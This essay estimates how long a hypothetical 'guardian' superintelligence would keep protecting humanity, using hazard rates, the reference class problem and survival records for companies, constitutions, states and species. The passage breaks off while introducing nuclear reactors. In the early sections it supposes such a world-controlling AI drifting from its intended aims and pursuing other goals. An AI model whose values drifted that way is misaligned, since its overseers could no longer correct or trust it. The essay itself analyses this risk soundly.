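# Combining reference classes to estimate how long a guardian superintelligence would last

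## What a guardian is and what it means to estimate its failure rate

An existential risk is a danger that could drive humanity extinct or permanently ruin its prospects. Common examples are engineered pandemics and an artificial intelligence (AI) that escapes human control. Some writers doubt that human institutions can manage all such dangers indefinitely, since a single lapse could be irreversible, and they propose giving the job to a guardian. A guardian, which has never existed, would be an aligned superintelligence with the standing task of protecting humanity from all other existential risks. They are "other" risks because superintelligence is itself an existential risk. "Superintelligence" means an AI far more capable than people at practically everything, and "aligned" means that it pursues the goals its makers intended.

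A guardian is close to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a "singleton". *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) uses the word for a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, strong enough to prevent any threat to its own supremacy, and gives a friendly superintelligent machine as one example. Such a machine might enforce a few background conditions, such as basic security, and be almost undetectable in daily life. A guardian would need much of a singleton's power, because it would have to stop anyone, anywhere, from doing the few things that could end civilisation.

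That concentration is why durability matters so much. "All the eggs are in one basket," as Bostrom put it. When a single state goes wrong, other states can intervene, some of its people can leave, and better-run countries offer a model for reform. Those correctives disappear when one agency has power over everything. A guardian also holds back threats without eliminating them. The knowledge of how to make a lethal pathogen remains even if the guardian prevents its use, and people protected for a thousand years may have kept no defences of their own. If humanity relies entirely on the guardian, its failure exposes them to all the risks it held back, perhaps in a worse form than before.

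A guardian fails if it is destroyed, stops doing its task, or comes to pursue something else. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) examines how artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any task a human can) might stabilise institutions. It concludes that if copies of such a system existed all over the Earth, only a global catastrophe or deliberate action by an intelligent opponent could destroy it. A guardian could also keep running with the same aims but no longer be able to keep up with the threats. Its aims might change because a system that acts in the world has to keep learning about it, and Forethought could not rule out that this learning would sometimes shift the system's values.

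A single failure rate combines outcomes that are not equally bad. If the guardian is destroyed, people are exposed to the old dangers again, whereas if its aims change, they face a superintelligence that already controls the world. The rate also includes cases where people deliberately retire the guardian, even for good reasons. Replacing worn-out hardware does not count as a failure, because only the protection has to last.

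Whether anybody could build a durable guardian is a different question from how long a guardian would last if people did build one. Builders have known since Roman times how to make a bridge that stands for two thousand years, but most bridges don't last that long. Forethought, which argues that AGI-run institutions could last for millions of years, says that its claims concern feasibility "as opposed to likelihood". Its conditions are also demanding, since most of the world's economic and military powers would have to agree to set the institution up and give it the means to defend itself, and somebody would have to pay for the stabilising measures. A real guardian might be a rushed job or a political compromise, and so less durable than the best one people could build.

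The failure rate is used to estimate how long a guardian would last, assuming that one exists and starts out aligned. It doesn't include the chance that nobody builds one or that the first attempt has the wrong goals from the start. Estimating the overall odds of long-term safety requires multiplying the chance that an aligned guardian is built by the chance that it lasts.

### Hazard rates and half-lives

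Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that deals with how long things last. Its basic quantity is the survival probability, the chance of no failure up to some time T. The hazard rate, written λ, is the chance of failing per year, given survival so far. Suppose λ is the same every year. The chance of getting through one year is then about 1 − λ, and the chance of getting through T years in a row is about (1 − λ) multiplied by itself T times. For small λ this is very nearly

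survival probability = exp(−λT),

where exp is the exponential function. The half-life is the time by which half of a class has failed. With a constant hazard rate it equals 0.693/λ, as the engineering statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, sets out; 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2.

Radioactive decay has a constant hazard rate. Ord (2025) points out in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that under such a rate, the half-life is also the median remaining life from any moment onwards. A guardian with a constant hazard rate that had already lasted half a million years would be as likely to survive any further period as a new one.

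Now take a guardian with an even chance of lasting a million years. Its half-life is a million years, so

λ = 0.693 / 1,000,000 ≈ 0.0000007,

or about 7 in 10 million per year. Its mean life, 1/λ, comes out longer, at about 1.44 million years, because a few very long lives pull the average up.

A 50% chance of survival is a low standard for a guardian on which everything depends. By Ord's formula, the period over which something is 99% likely to survive is roughly a seventieth of its half-life. For a guardian with a million-year half-life, that period is only about 14,500 years. To be 99% likely to survive the full million years, the guardian would need a hazard rate of about 1 in 100 million per year. The table gives the conversion for a range of constant rates.

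| Hazard rate per year | Half-life | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 10,000 years | Chance of lasting 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 69 years | 37% | practically nil | practically nil |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,900 years | 99% | 37% | practically nil |
| 1 in 1 million | 690,000 years | 99.99% | 99% | 37% |
| 7 in 10 million | 1 million years | 99.993% | 99.3% | 50% |
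| 1 in 100 million | 69 million years | 99.9999% | 99.99% | 99% |

The assumption of a constant hazard rate might well not hold for a guardian. *Hazard Function*, a reference page from the engineers' association IEEE, gives the general rule that the survival probability is exp(−H), where H is the cumulative hazard, the sum of the hazard over the whole period. A guardian therefore has an even chance of lasting a million years if its cumulative hazard is 0.693, however that hazard is spread over time. It could run a 20% risk of failing in its first century and still meet the target, provided its hazard rate afterwards averaged a little under 5 in 10 million per year.

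There is some reason to expect such a pattern. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which rulers who can secure their position for ten years use that time to secure it for twenty more, and then for another forty. Suppose a guardian did the same, with an illustrative 1% risk of failure at each stage. It would have an 84% chance of surviving seventeen stages, which would last more than a million years in total. If the hazard rate had instead stayed at its first-decade level, the guardian's half-life would have been about 690 years.

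Records of past failures may not reveal whether a hazard rate is constant. Ord found that a constant hazard rate fitted AI agents' success on tasks of different lengths fairly well, but later withdrew the idea in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Zhao (2026) then proved, in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, that the curve of success rate against task length cannot settle the question. A group can show a falling hazard rate even though every member has a constant one, because the fragile members fail early and the sturdy ones remain. A falling hazard rate in the pooled history of companies or states could have the same cause. A constant rate is still the natural starting point for converting between rates and lifetimes, since it needs only one number.

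A guardian's failure rate is a fact about the guardian, separate from a forecaster's uncertainty about it. Forethought distinguishes the two by imagining an observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours and knows how often a given kind of institution survives. Without that knowledge, we can only say something like "this institution is 50% likely to be very stable". Estimating a guardian's failure rate means forming an opinion about what such an observer would know.

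### Predicting from similar cases

No guardian has ever existed, so the methods for estimating its failure rate come from more ordinary problems. One is the inside view, an estimate based on the workings of the particular case. For example, a site manager might estimate how long a block of flats will take to build by adding up the weeks needed for the foundations, frame, roof and fittings, then allowing some time for bad weather, for a total of twelve months.

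To take an outside view, the developer sets aside the details of the foundations and the roof and looks at how long similar buildings have taken. The set of past cases is the reference class, and the frequency of an outcome within it is the base rate. *Optimism Bias and Contingency at Homes England* (Bartlett, Budzier et al., 2024), a report for the UK government's housing agency for England, uses international data on building projects. Seven in ten went over budget, which is a base rate. Schedules overran by 32% on average, so the developer should expect the twelve-month job to take nearly sixteen months. The developer then adjusts the estimate if this project is riskier or safer than the others in the class.

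The outside view gained its reputation by predicting better than confident insiders. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg 2006) credits the idea to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky and retells Kahneman's story about a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members guessed that they needed between 18 and 30 months. One of them, an expert on curricula, then tried to recall how similar teams had done. About 40% had given up, and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The expert could think of no reason why this team should do better. The team finished after eight years. The expert had known the relevant facts when making the first guess but had not thought to use them.

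Reference class forecasting is harder to apply to a guardian. Flyvbjerg, an advocate of the method, concedes that it can miss outcomes more extreme than any precedent, and that the right class is harder to choose when the technology is new. The choice takes work even for ordinary projects. Bartlett and colleagues left Portuguese roads out of their forecasts for British ones because the two sets of records differed statistically. They could check this because Britain has records of its own roads. There are no records of guardians, so nobody can test whether companies, for example, belong in the same class.

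The estimate has to rest on things a guardian resembles, and there are several. Like an institution, it would have a purpose that outlives the parts carrying it out. Like a state, it would hold power over people, some of whom might want to overthrow it. Like an organism, it would have to repair itself and draw energy from its surroundings for as long as it lasted. It would also be a machine, with a design, backup copies and components that wear out.

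The failure rates of these classes differ by several powers of ten. Over short periods, that may hardly matter. At a hazard rate of either 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million per year, a guardian would almost certainly survive its first century. Over a million years, its chance of surviving would be better than one in three at the lower rate but practically zero at the higher one.

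## Why no single reference class is the right one

If one of these classes were the right one for a guardian, a forecaster could use its failure rate and ignore the others. Philosophers have been looking since the nineteenth century for a rule for choosing the right class, mostly in much easier cases than this one.

The English logician John Venn, whose *The Logic of Chance* first appeared in 1866, gave an example with invented figures. Nine in ten English people who move to Madeira suffer for it, while nine in ten people with consumption (tuberculosis) benefit. John Smith is English and has consumption. Both statistics could be true and both apply to him, but they support opposite answers about whether he should go. This is the reference class problem. A probability taken from past cases depends on how the forecaster classifies the new case, and the new case always fits more than one class.

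Frequentists need a reference class because they define a probability as the frequency of an outcome within one. In 2007 the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that the main rival theories need one too. The classical theory assigns equal probability to each possible case, so the answer depends on how someone divides the possibilities into cases. On the propensity theory, a probability is the tendency of a physical set-up to produce an outcome, and any event belongs to many set-ups. Hájek finds similar problems in versions of the logical theory, which treats probability as the support that evidence gives to a claim, and of subjectivism, which treats it as a person's degree of belief.

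Some accounts of probability avoid the reference class problem, such as a subjectivism that accepts any consistent set of beliefs. Hájek objects that these accounts leave unclear why a probability should guide anyone's decisions. For example, a person can believe without contradiction that a guardian has an 80% chance of lasting a million years. Nobody else has a reason to act on that number until the person explains the basis for it, and that explanation requires choosing a reference class.

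Hájek thinks part of the puzzle dissolves. Smith has one probability of suffering in Madeira given that Smith is English and another given that Smith has consumption, and the two don't contradict each other. Similarly, a guardian can have one failure rate as an institution and another as a machine. Anyone deciding whether to rely on the guardian still needs to know which rate to use, and Hájek concedes that this part of the problem remains.

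### Rules for choosing a class

The best-known rule comes from the philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach, who in 1949 recommended the narrowest class with reliable statistics. An insurer pricing a policy for a fifty-year-old smoker should use the death rate of fifty-year-old smokers if it has enough records of them, and widen the class if it doesn't.

The narrowest class for a guardian is the class of guardians, which is empty. A forecaster who follows Reichenbach has to widen it until it has members with a record, and can do so in many ways. Dropping the requirement that the protector be a machine brings in armies and states, while dropping the requirement that the machine protect anybody brings in satellites and power stations. Neither of these classes contains the other, so neither is narrower.

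Unlike John Smith, who belonged to the class of Englishmen, a guardian is not a member of the classes we might compare it to, such as companies, empires or organisms. To use the record of companies, a forecaster has to place both companies and the guardian in a wider class, such as organisations whose purpose outlives their staff, and then assume, without being able to test it, that companies are a fair sample of that class.

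In *Beyond Specificity* (1989), the philosopher Henry Kyburg gives three ways to settle a conflict between two reference classes. One is Reichenbach's preference for the narrower class. For example, most birds fly, but if Tweety is a penguin, the forecaster should use the rate for penguins.

Under another rule, the forecaster accounts for how the case was selected. Kyburg imagines a room with ten cages. Nine of them hold one sparrow and two penguins each, and the tenth holds 171 sparrows and two penguins. Of the 200 birds in the room, 180 can fly. But if somebody picks a cage at random and then a bird at random from that cage, the bird has only about a 40% chance of being able to fly, because penguins outnumber sparrows in nine of the ten cages. Under the remaining rule, the forecaster uses a full set of records rather than part of it. If 75% of a sample of 10,000 birds can fly, the forecaster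 should use that figure rather than the 50% found in a subset of 5,000 of those birds.

None of these rules helps forecasters choose between companies and organisms, because neither class is part of the other, nobody will draw a guardian at random from a collection, and the two sets of records have no members in common. Kyburg tentatively concluded that forecasters need no other rules, which would leave them without a rule for this conflict.

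Kyburg's wider theory also covers the choice between a narrow class with few records and a broad class with many. The narrow class takes priority only if its record conflicts with the broad class's rate; otherwise the forecaster may use the more precise figure. For a guardian, the nearest class with any members might be AI systems that somebody has given a long-running task. Suppose one such system has run for twenty years without failing. That record fits a hazard rate of 1 in 1,000 per year almost as well as a rate of 1 in a billion. It conflicts with hardly any precise figure from other classes, so the forecaster may adopt the rate for companies, or the rate for bacteria. The company rate would be precise because many companies have failed, but that has no bearing on whether a guardian resembles them.

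A cautious forecaster might report the whole range of estimates instead of choosing one class. If the failure probability is 40% in one class and 60% in another, "between 40% and 60%" is a useful answer. For a guardian, classes with very different hazard rates could give failure probabilities from nearly 0% to 99% over 10,000 years, a range too wide to be of much use.

Lawyers face a similar problem, made worse because each side in a trial wants a class that suits its case. Cheng (2009), in *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, imagines a plaintiff who gets cancer after a chemical spill and tries to show that the spill doubled her risk. Her lawyer wants her risk before the spill to look small, so he compares her with women under fifty who have no family history of cancer. The defendant's lawyer points out that she smokes, which raises the estimate of her earlier risk. A class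 defined by every known fact about her would contain only her, so it would provide no statistics.

Cheng's solution is to treat choosing a class as choosing a statistical model. Someone who wants to predict students' grades from their hours of study could draw a straight line through the data or a wiggly curve that passes closer to every point. The curve fits the old data better but predicts new students' grades worse, because it follows random noise. A class that is too narrow has the same fault, while one that is too broad leaves out useful information. Statisticians have criteria for striking a balance. A common one, Akaike's, gives each model the score

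2k − 2 ln L,

where k is the number of quantities the model estimates from the data and L is the probability that the fitted model assigns to the observed outcomes. The model with the lowest score wins. Cheng doesn't claim that such criteria can find the best of all possible classes. They only have to show a court which side has proposed the better one.

That limit would not matter much in a dispute about a guardian, which also tends to have two sides. But L is calculated from outcomes, and no guardian has lasted or failed. With no observations, L is 1 for every model and ln L is 0, so companies and bacteria get exactly the same score if each class supplies a single hazard rate. The method could help to decide whether large and small companies belong in one class, since both have records, but not whether a guardian belongs with either.

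### Why more data would not settle it

Outcomes help people who make many predictions. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) describes a hospital that wants to know which patients are likely to be readmitted. The hospital has two models that both match the records for every group of patients it has checked, but they often disagree about individual patients.

The hospital can use those disagreements to test the models. Suppose model A predicts an average readmission risk of 30% for a group of 1,000 patients, and model B predicts 10%. The hospital counts how many were readmitted. Whatever the count, at least one model was wrong by ten percentage points or more, and the hospital can correct it. Each correction reduces a model's squared error, the average of the squared gaps between its predictions and what happened. Squared error can't fall below zero, so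 the hospital can make only a limited number of large corrections before the two models agree about nearly everyone. Roth and Tolbert estimate that a hospital with fairly accurate models would need on the order of 800 rounds of correction and 34,000 records to get the models within five percentage points of each other for 95% of patients.

As Roth and Tolbert stress, this doesn't solve the problem for an individual case. There would be only one guardian. A forecaster who compares it to companies and one who compares it to bacteria disagree about a single outcome that hasn't happened, so there are no outcomes to count.

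Forecasters might add the guardian to a huge set of predictions about how long things last, covering firms, dynasties, species and satellites, and then reconcile their models until the models agreed on nearly every case. But the reconciliation guarantee still allows the models to disagree by any amount on a small share of cases, and something as unusual as a guardian could easily be among them.

### How the game of tennis started

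Much of the current argument about choosing reference classes goes back to an exchange between people trying to predict the effects of advanced AI. In June 2008 the economist Robin Hanson suggested that the future economy might follow a change as dramatic as the agricultural and industrial revolutions. His reference class had about four members, each of which brought much faster growth: the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. The farming population doubled about every 860 years, while the industrial economy now doubles roughly every 15. Extending the pattern, Hanson projected that the next economy would double every week or two.

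In *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting* (2009), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, a contributor called taw favoured forecasting from reference classes but could see no clear criterion for choosing among them. taw's example was climate scientists, who seem very reliable as members of the class "mainstream science" but much less so as members of "highly politicized science". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, commented that many disputes end in "a game of reference class tennis", in which each side answers the other's class with one of its own. He usually examined the inner workings of the thing in question instead.

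In January 2010 taw applied the method to the "singularity", meaning explosive growth in machine intelligence. Taw classed belief in it with all past beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil, which have a success rate of 0%. Yudkowsky replied with *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (Yudkowsky, 2010). Taw and Hanson had different classes, and Yudkowsky could produce a third, consisting of the origin of life and the point at which human design took over from evolution. Judging by that class, anyone who expects things to go on much as before will look far too cautious. People will easily explain why one of the three classes was the right comparison once they know the outcome, but they can't do so beforehand.

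Yudkowsky also questioned how far the evidence for the outside view extends. In one experiment, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, which is when they had said they usually finished. A forecaster there has many past cases that resemble the new one about as much as they resemble each other. Yudkowsky compares this to drawing another ball from the same barrel. Hanson's four transitions are spread over half a billion years and have little in common, so the outside view's success with homework is weak evidence that it works for such transitions. In the discussion under the post, Yudkowsky added that people in such cases tend to search for a class that supports what they already believe, and calling the result an outside view then hides their reasons for choosing it.

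In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) proposes looking for the mechanisms behind growth in intelligence instead of extending historical analogies. He uses the example of the first nuclear reactor, which the physicist Enrico Fermi's team started up in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 more, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because a small share of the neutrons emerge late. If the neutrons released immediately had reached 1.0006 on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi knew this and pulled out the control rod in careful steps. Somebody who only extended the curve of past readings would have had no warning that the reaction could speed up so much. But Fermi had a good theory of neutrons and uranium, and Yudkowsky admits that nobody understands machine intelligence nearly as well. Nobody understands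 guardians that well either, so a forecaster can't yet replace the historical record with a calculation from mechanisms.

Hanson thought the 2010 post was unfair because he had continued to discuss Yudkowsky's arguments long after June 2008 and had never claimed that one projection was all there was to say. Yudkowsky accepted that Hanson didn't usually try to end debate, but thought he had done so in the 2008 post by warning readers to expect "excuses" from people who said the next transition would be different.

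Hanson's more important reply was that the inside and outside views are two ends of a continuum. Every forecast relies on abstractions. An outside view uses surface features that have proved useful before, such as growth rates, while an inside view uses deeper ones, such as "intelligence" and "self-improving", and longer chains of inference. For either kind, people can ask what the abstraction leaves out and how well others have predicted with it. In a comment on taw's 2009 post, Hanson had also proposed collecting a history of past disputes and checking which rules of thumb had favoured the side that turned out to be right.

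This reply helps less here, because a guardian has no track record. It still exposes a weakness in Yudkowsky's position, since a forecaster who gives up reference classes has to judge which similarities matter and may use untested concepts to do so. The outside view also has successes beyond homework. Another commenter mentioned the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that simple statistical models generally beat experts at predicting political events. But Yudkowsky's doubts about a sample of four very different transitions stand, and they apply more strongly to a guardian.

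The phrase has since spread. LessWrong's page *Inside/Outside View* presents it as Yudkowsky's response to Hanson, though Yudkowsky had already used it in a 2009 comment on taw's post. Wikipedia's article *Reference class forecasting* treats it as another name for the reference class problem. That usage is a little loose, since a forecaster can face the problem with nobody to argue with.

### Playing the game with a guardian

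Suppose two people are arguing about how long a guardian would last. One cites fallen empires like Rome's and the Mongols', which had enormous power and lost it, and concludes that a guardian would lose its power too. The other cites long-lived lineages like bacteria, which have been repairing and copying themselves for billions of years, and argues that a guardian that could do the same might last as long.

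The first speaker objects to the comparison with lineages because lineages survive by changing, whereas a guardian whose aims evolved would have failed. The other objects to the comparison with empires because empires fell to rivals and to quarrels over succession, whereas a guardian would have no rivals and no heirs. Both objections are reasonable, but each only weakens the opponent's comparison, and neither speaker has given a reason to trust their own.

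Empires and lineages would give very different estimates of how long a guardian would last. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all empires fall within 200 years and half of all lineages die out within two million years. A guardian's chance of lasting a thousand years would then be about 3% based on empires and 99.97% based on lineages.

Both speakers have also chosen their cases by outcome, since by definition all fallen empires failed and all long-lived lineages survived. A fairer comparison would count every empire, including any that still exists, and every lineage, including the great majority that died out. This would give each class a base rate, though the two rates could still differ greatly.

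### Ways to discipline the choice

One remedy is to fix the classes before looking at their rates. At the end of the 2009 post, taw noted that the problem doesn't arise if people agree on the classes in advance, as they reasonably can when forecasting the cost of public projects. Two people arguing about how long a guardian would last could write down a definition, such as "any government that ruled at least a million people", and count everything that fits. That would prevent them from counting only the empires that fell. It would do less to stop them from choosing a definition for the answer it gives, because everybody already knows that bacteria have lasted longer than empires.

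People can also agree on a class that turns out to be irrelevant. *Multitudinous outside views*, a later post on the same problem, discusses forecasts of an epidemic and of the American response to it. With hindsight, its author can name classes that would have worked well, but doesn't see how that would have helped anyone choose them beforehand.

A more demanding requirement is that the members of a class fail from causes that could also make a guardian fail. Reference classes work because things that look alike often work alike. For example, students finish their essays late for much the same reasons each time. Many companies fail because their customers go to a competitor, so they are a poor guide to a guardian that has no competitors. Companies that drift from their founders' purpose under successive managers are a better guide, since a guardian that keeps learning might drift too. In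 2010, Yudkowsky suggested to Hanson a similar test, which is to list the underlying events without their labels and see how much they still imply about the new case.

The drawback of this requirement is that the forecaster needs some idea of how a guardian would work. Two people who disagree about whether its values could drift will disagree about which company failures to count. But that disagreement is more specific than one about whether a guardian is like an empire or a bacterium.

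The guardian might also change the causes of collapse. Economists call this problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who warned that patterns in past data can break down when a new policy changes how people behave. Yudkowsky (2013) uses it to argue against the outside view. Rebels have overthrown many states, for example, but they might not try to overthrow a superintelligence, or might try in unprecedented ways.

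The strictest test, suggested by Yudkowsky's barrel, is that the new case should differ from the members of a class no more than they differ from one another. Companies, empires and bacteria all fail this test. A bakery and an oil company, for example, have far more in common with each other than either has with a superintelligence that guards a planet.

A guardian superintelligence can fit in a reference class only if the class's members are extremely varied. One candidate is everything that keeps going by replacing its own parts, which would include bacteria, banks, monasteries and power grids. A guardian might differ from these no more than a bank differs from a bacterium. But such a class gives the forecaster a wide range of possible failure rates instead of a single one. *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023) quotes Kahneman's advice for ordinary forecasts, which is to look at more than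 one class and think further if their statistics disagree.

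## What institutions, states, organisms and machines each suggest

Forecasters who follow Kahneman's advice to look at several reference classes need to put the records on one scale, and they can use the hazard rate per year. They also need to know what counts as an ending in each record. People who compile records of companies or states use tests that are easy to apply, such as whether a name has disappeared from a list, and these may not match what would count as failure for a guardian. Changing the test can change the hazard rate by a factor of ten or more.

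### Institutions

Companies on a stock exchange have to publish accounts, so researchers can follow thousands of them from year to year. *The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) covers 26,561 companies on North American markets between 1950 and 2009. It defines a company's birth as the year it first reports sales and its death as the year it stops reporting them.

Daepp and colleagues found that a company's hazard rate was about the same at every age, apart from being slightly lower in the first few years after listing. They found little sign of the effects that scholars had proposed when disagreeing about how age affects a company's chances. Scholars had suggested that young firms might be fragile because they lack experience and contacts, or safe for a while because they are still spending the money they started with. Old firms might grow rigid, or become so specialised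 that a change in the market ruins them.

The estimated hazard rate depends on how one treats companies whose lives extend beyond the study period. About a quarter of the sample was already trading in 1950 or still trading in 2009. Excluding those companies gives a hazard rate of about 10% per year and a half-life of seven years, which understates survival because the longest lives are missing. Including them gives a rate of 5.8% per year and a half-life of twelve years. Two other methods, which don't assume a constant rate, give a half-life of between ten and eleven years.

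Hardly any company would last a century at these rates. At 10% per year, the chance is about 1 in 22,000. Daepp and colleagues calculate that if the world had 100 million such companies, some 4,500 would last a century and none would last two centuries. But several companies in Japan and Europe have traded for hundreds of years, and one Japanese firm, Kongo Gumi, lasted from 578 to 2006. These firms may belong to a group that is less likely to fail in any given year than listed North American companies. They still show that a constant rate fitted to a few decades of data can badly underestimate the chance of lasting for centuries.

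Only 8% of the company deaths in the study were bankruptcies or liquidations. Mergers and acquisitions made up 45%, and most of the other companies left the stock market or stopped reporting for some other reason. If only bankruptcy and liquidation count as death, and their share is the same at every age, the hazard rate drops to about 0.5% per year and the half-life rises to around 140 years.

Neither count would match a guardian's failures. A takeover that kept the hardware running but gave it a different purpose would be a failure, while a merger that left the guardian's task alone would not. The database also misses changes of purpose that happen without an acquisition. Nokia started as a pulp mill and ended up making phones. A company that changes like that counts as surviving in these records as long as it reports sales, but a guardian whose purpose changed that much would have failed.

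National constitutions are a better guide to that kind of failure. Like a guardian's goals, a constitution is meant to keep directing something powerful long after the people who wrote it have died. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) covers 792 constitutions from almost every independent state between 1789 and 2006. Governments had replaced 518 of them and suspended another 82, which left 192 in force. Half of all constitutions end by age 18 and only 19% last 50 years, so the average hazard rate is between 3% and 4% per year.

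A constitution's hazard rate varies somewhat with age. I-CONnect's *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009) quotes a later book by the same three researchers, in which the rate peaks at about 2.7% per year at age fifteen and falls to 2% by age fifty. In 2007 they had found two peaks, at around ages ten and thirty-five, and a higher average rate. The rate might keep falling in old age, but few constitutions have lasted that long. The Local reports a count by Ginsburg and Melton in which only 14 of 900 national constitutions had reached 100, although many of the others had been adopted less than a century earlier.

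Elkins and colleagues count a constitution as dead when a government suspends it or replaces it without following its amendment procedure. They count any change made under that procedure as an amendment, however large. South Korea has rewritten its whole constitution by amendment several times, while Afghanistan made minor changes in 1990 and called the result a new constitution. These cases are unusual. Across 92 features, the researchers found a correlation of 0.53 between a new constitution and the one before it, compared with 0.98 between a text and its amended version.

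Counting regime changes instead of new constitutions would give a different history. Chile's 1980 constitution, which the dictator Augusto Pinochet commissioned, survived the return to democracy with amendments. The Dominican Republic went through 29 constitutions after 1844, and Elkins and colleagues describe its government as authoritarian throughout.

Constitutions last longer if people can change them. Elkins and colleagues estimate that a constitution that is fairly easy to amend has a 70% chance of lasting fifty years, compared with 13% for one that is fairly hard to change. A guardian that can revise its aims may also last longer, because one with fixed aims might break down, or people might turn against it, when circumstances change. But enough small revisions could leave it pursuing different aims from the ones its designers gave it.

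### States

States last longer than companies or constitutions. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) gives start and end dates for more than 440 states, from the first Egyptian dynasties in about 3100 BCE to 2021. Kemp defines a state as a set of central institutions that extract resources from the people of a territory and impose rules on them. The dataset leaves out city-states and thirty societies whose dates or statehood were too uncertain.

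In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues applied survival analysis to premodern states. They used 324 from MOROS and 291 from Seshat, a databank of past societies, according to Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024). In both sets, the hazard rate rose for about two centuries and then levelled off. The average state lasted around 200 years.

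If the hazard rate had been constant, an average life of 200 years would mean a rate of 0.5% per year. Since the rate started low and rose, it must have levelled off above 0.5%. A state that had survived its first two centuries therefore had worse prospects than a new one. If a guardian aged in the same way, a first century without failures would make it look safer than it was.

Other researchers have found no such ageing. Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, studied 168 empires with an average life of 298 years and a median of 210. A constant hazard rate, here about 0.34% per year, would put the median at 0.693 times the average, or 207 years, which is close to the observed figure. A statistical test found no significant departure from a constant rate, but the test was lenient because Ciliberti took the average from the same data. An earlier study by Samuel Arbesman also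 found a constant rate, with an average life of about 220 years, but it covered only 41 empires. *Cliophysics*, a study of political instability in Africa, reports that in some countries the risk is high at first, then steady for a time, then rises again.

The constant rate fits the longest-lived empires less well. At that rate, about six of the 168 would be expected to last a thousand years, and Ciliberti's five longest-lived empires all did. But two of them, Elam in Iran and the Pandyan dynasty in southern India, lasted around 2,000 years, and the expected number lasting that long is only 0.2. Two cases with rough dates are weak evidence, but like Kongo Gumi, they suggest that a constant rate underestimates the chance of lasting a very long time.

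The researchers may disagree about ageing partly because they count different things. Kemp's end dates include the complete collapse of a society, a change of political form such as Rome's from republic to empire, and a change of dynasty after a coup. In Ciliberti's data, Rome and Byzantium are a single empire, but each Chinese dynasty is a separate one. Kemp thinks MOROS most urgently needs better rules for deciding when a state has continued.

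Chinese history shows how much the choice of unit matters. Haywood's *Here today, gone tomorrow?* reports that emperors' reigns ended at a constant rate from 221 BCE to 1911, with a half-life of ten years. Dynasties lasted up to about 300 years, according to a Washington State University statement about Scheffer and colleagues' results. The office of emperor, despite some interruptions, lasted more than two thousand years. Someone could use the same history to argue that a guardian would last a decade or millennia.

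Whether a change of dynasty should count as a failure depends on whether the state kept doing its job. A new dynasty often kept the old officials, collected the old taxes and defended the same borders, so its subjects may have been about as well protected as before. Counting every change of dynasty as a failure would then make protection look less durable than it was. On the other hand, a new dynasty often came to power after years of civil war. A kingdom could recover from a few years without effective government, but humanity might not recover from a few years without a guardian.

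### Organisms

An organism's hazard rate depends greatly on whether the reference class is individuals or species. A healthy thirty-year-old has about a 3 in 10,000 chance of dying within a year. According to Washington State University, people differ from states in that their risk of dying doubles every six or seven years. If the risk doubles every seven years from the age of thirty, it is about a thousand times higher at a hundred, or around 30% per year. Because the risk rises this fast, even a very large population contains nobody aged 150.

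If people kept the annual risk of death of a thirty-year-old, their half-life would be about 2,300 years. Ordinary lifespans are much shorter mostly because the body doesn't repair itself completely. A guardian that could replace every worn part might avoid this kind of ageing, but it would still face its own equivalents of accidents and murder.

Species last far longer than individual organisms because they replace their members. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) collect estimates of how often mammal species died out before humans began driving them to extinction in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*. The usual unit is extinctions per million species-years, which could be one species over a million years or a thousand species over a thousand years each. One estimate from fossils is 1.8, which means a hazard rate of 1.8 in a million per year and a half-life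 of 385,000 years. Another, for mammals of the past 66 million years, is 0.4, which gives a half-life of about 1.7 million years.

A much lower estimate of the extinction rate, 0.023 per million years, comes from genetic differences between living species, which biologists use to reconstruct when lineages split. That rate implies a half-life of 30 million years, though critics doubt that this method can measure extinction. The highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of almost 80, even though both are for extinction in the same group of animals. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues treat the risk as constant over time, which earlier studies of many groups found to be a good approximation.

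Gaps in the fossil record also affect estimates for individual groups. Species of hominins (humans and their extinct relatives) have a median recorded lifespan of about 620,000 years, and correcting for missing fossils raises it to 970,000. *Q&A*, an article on extinction, reproduces a table by the palaeontologist David Raup that gives average lifespans of one million years for mammals, ten million for recent bivalves such as clams, and thirteen million for a group of plankton called dinoflagellates. Mammals are therefore a fairly cautious choice of reference class.

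A person who dies at eighty faced an average hazard rate of about 1 in 80 per year. That is at least 7,000 times the rate for a mammal species, and about 500,000 times if the genetic estimate is correct. The individual is the better comparison for a guardian that runs as one system in one place and can't restore itself from a copy. A guardian with copies all over the world, each able to rebuild the others, looks more like a species.

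The record of how long species last can only help estimate when a guardian would be destroyed, since a species can change its behaviour without going extinct. A guardian could survive as long as a typical mammal species and spend most of that time not protecting people.

### Machines

Most machines wear out within decades, and their owners often scrap them before they fail. Nuclear reactors are a more useful comparison because engineers have published estimates of how often the worst accidents should happen, and the industry now has a long enough record to check them. The estimates come from probabilistic risk assessment, in which engineers list the combinations of faults that could cause an accident, estimate how often each component fails, and use those rates to calculate how often such a combination would occur.

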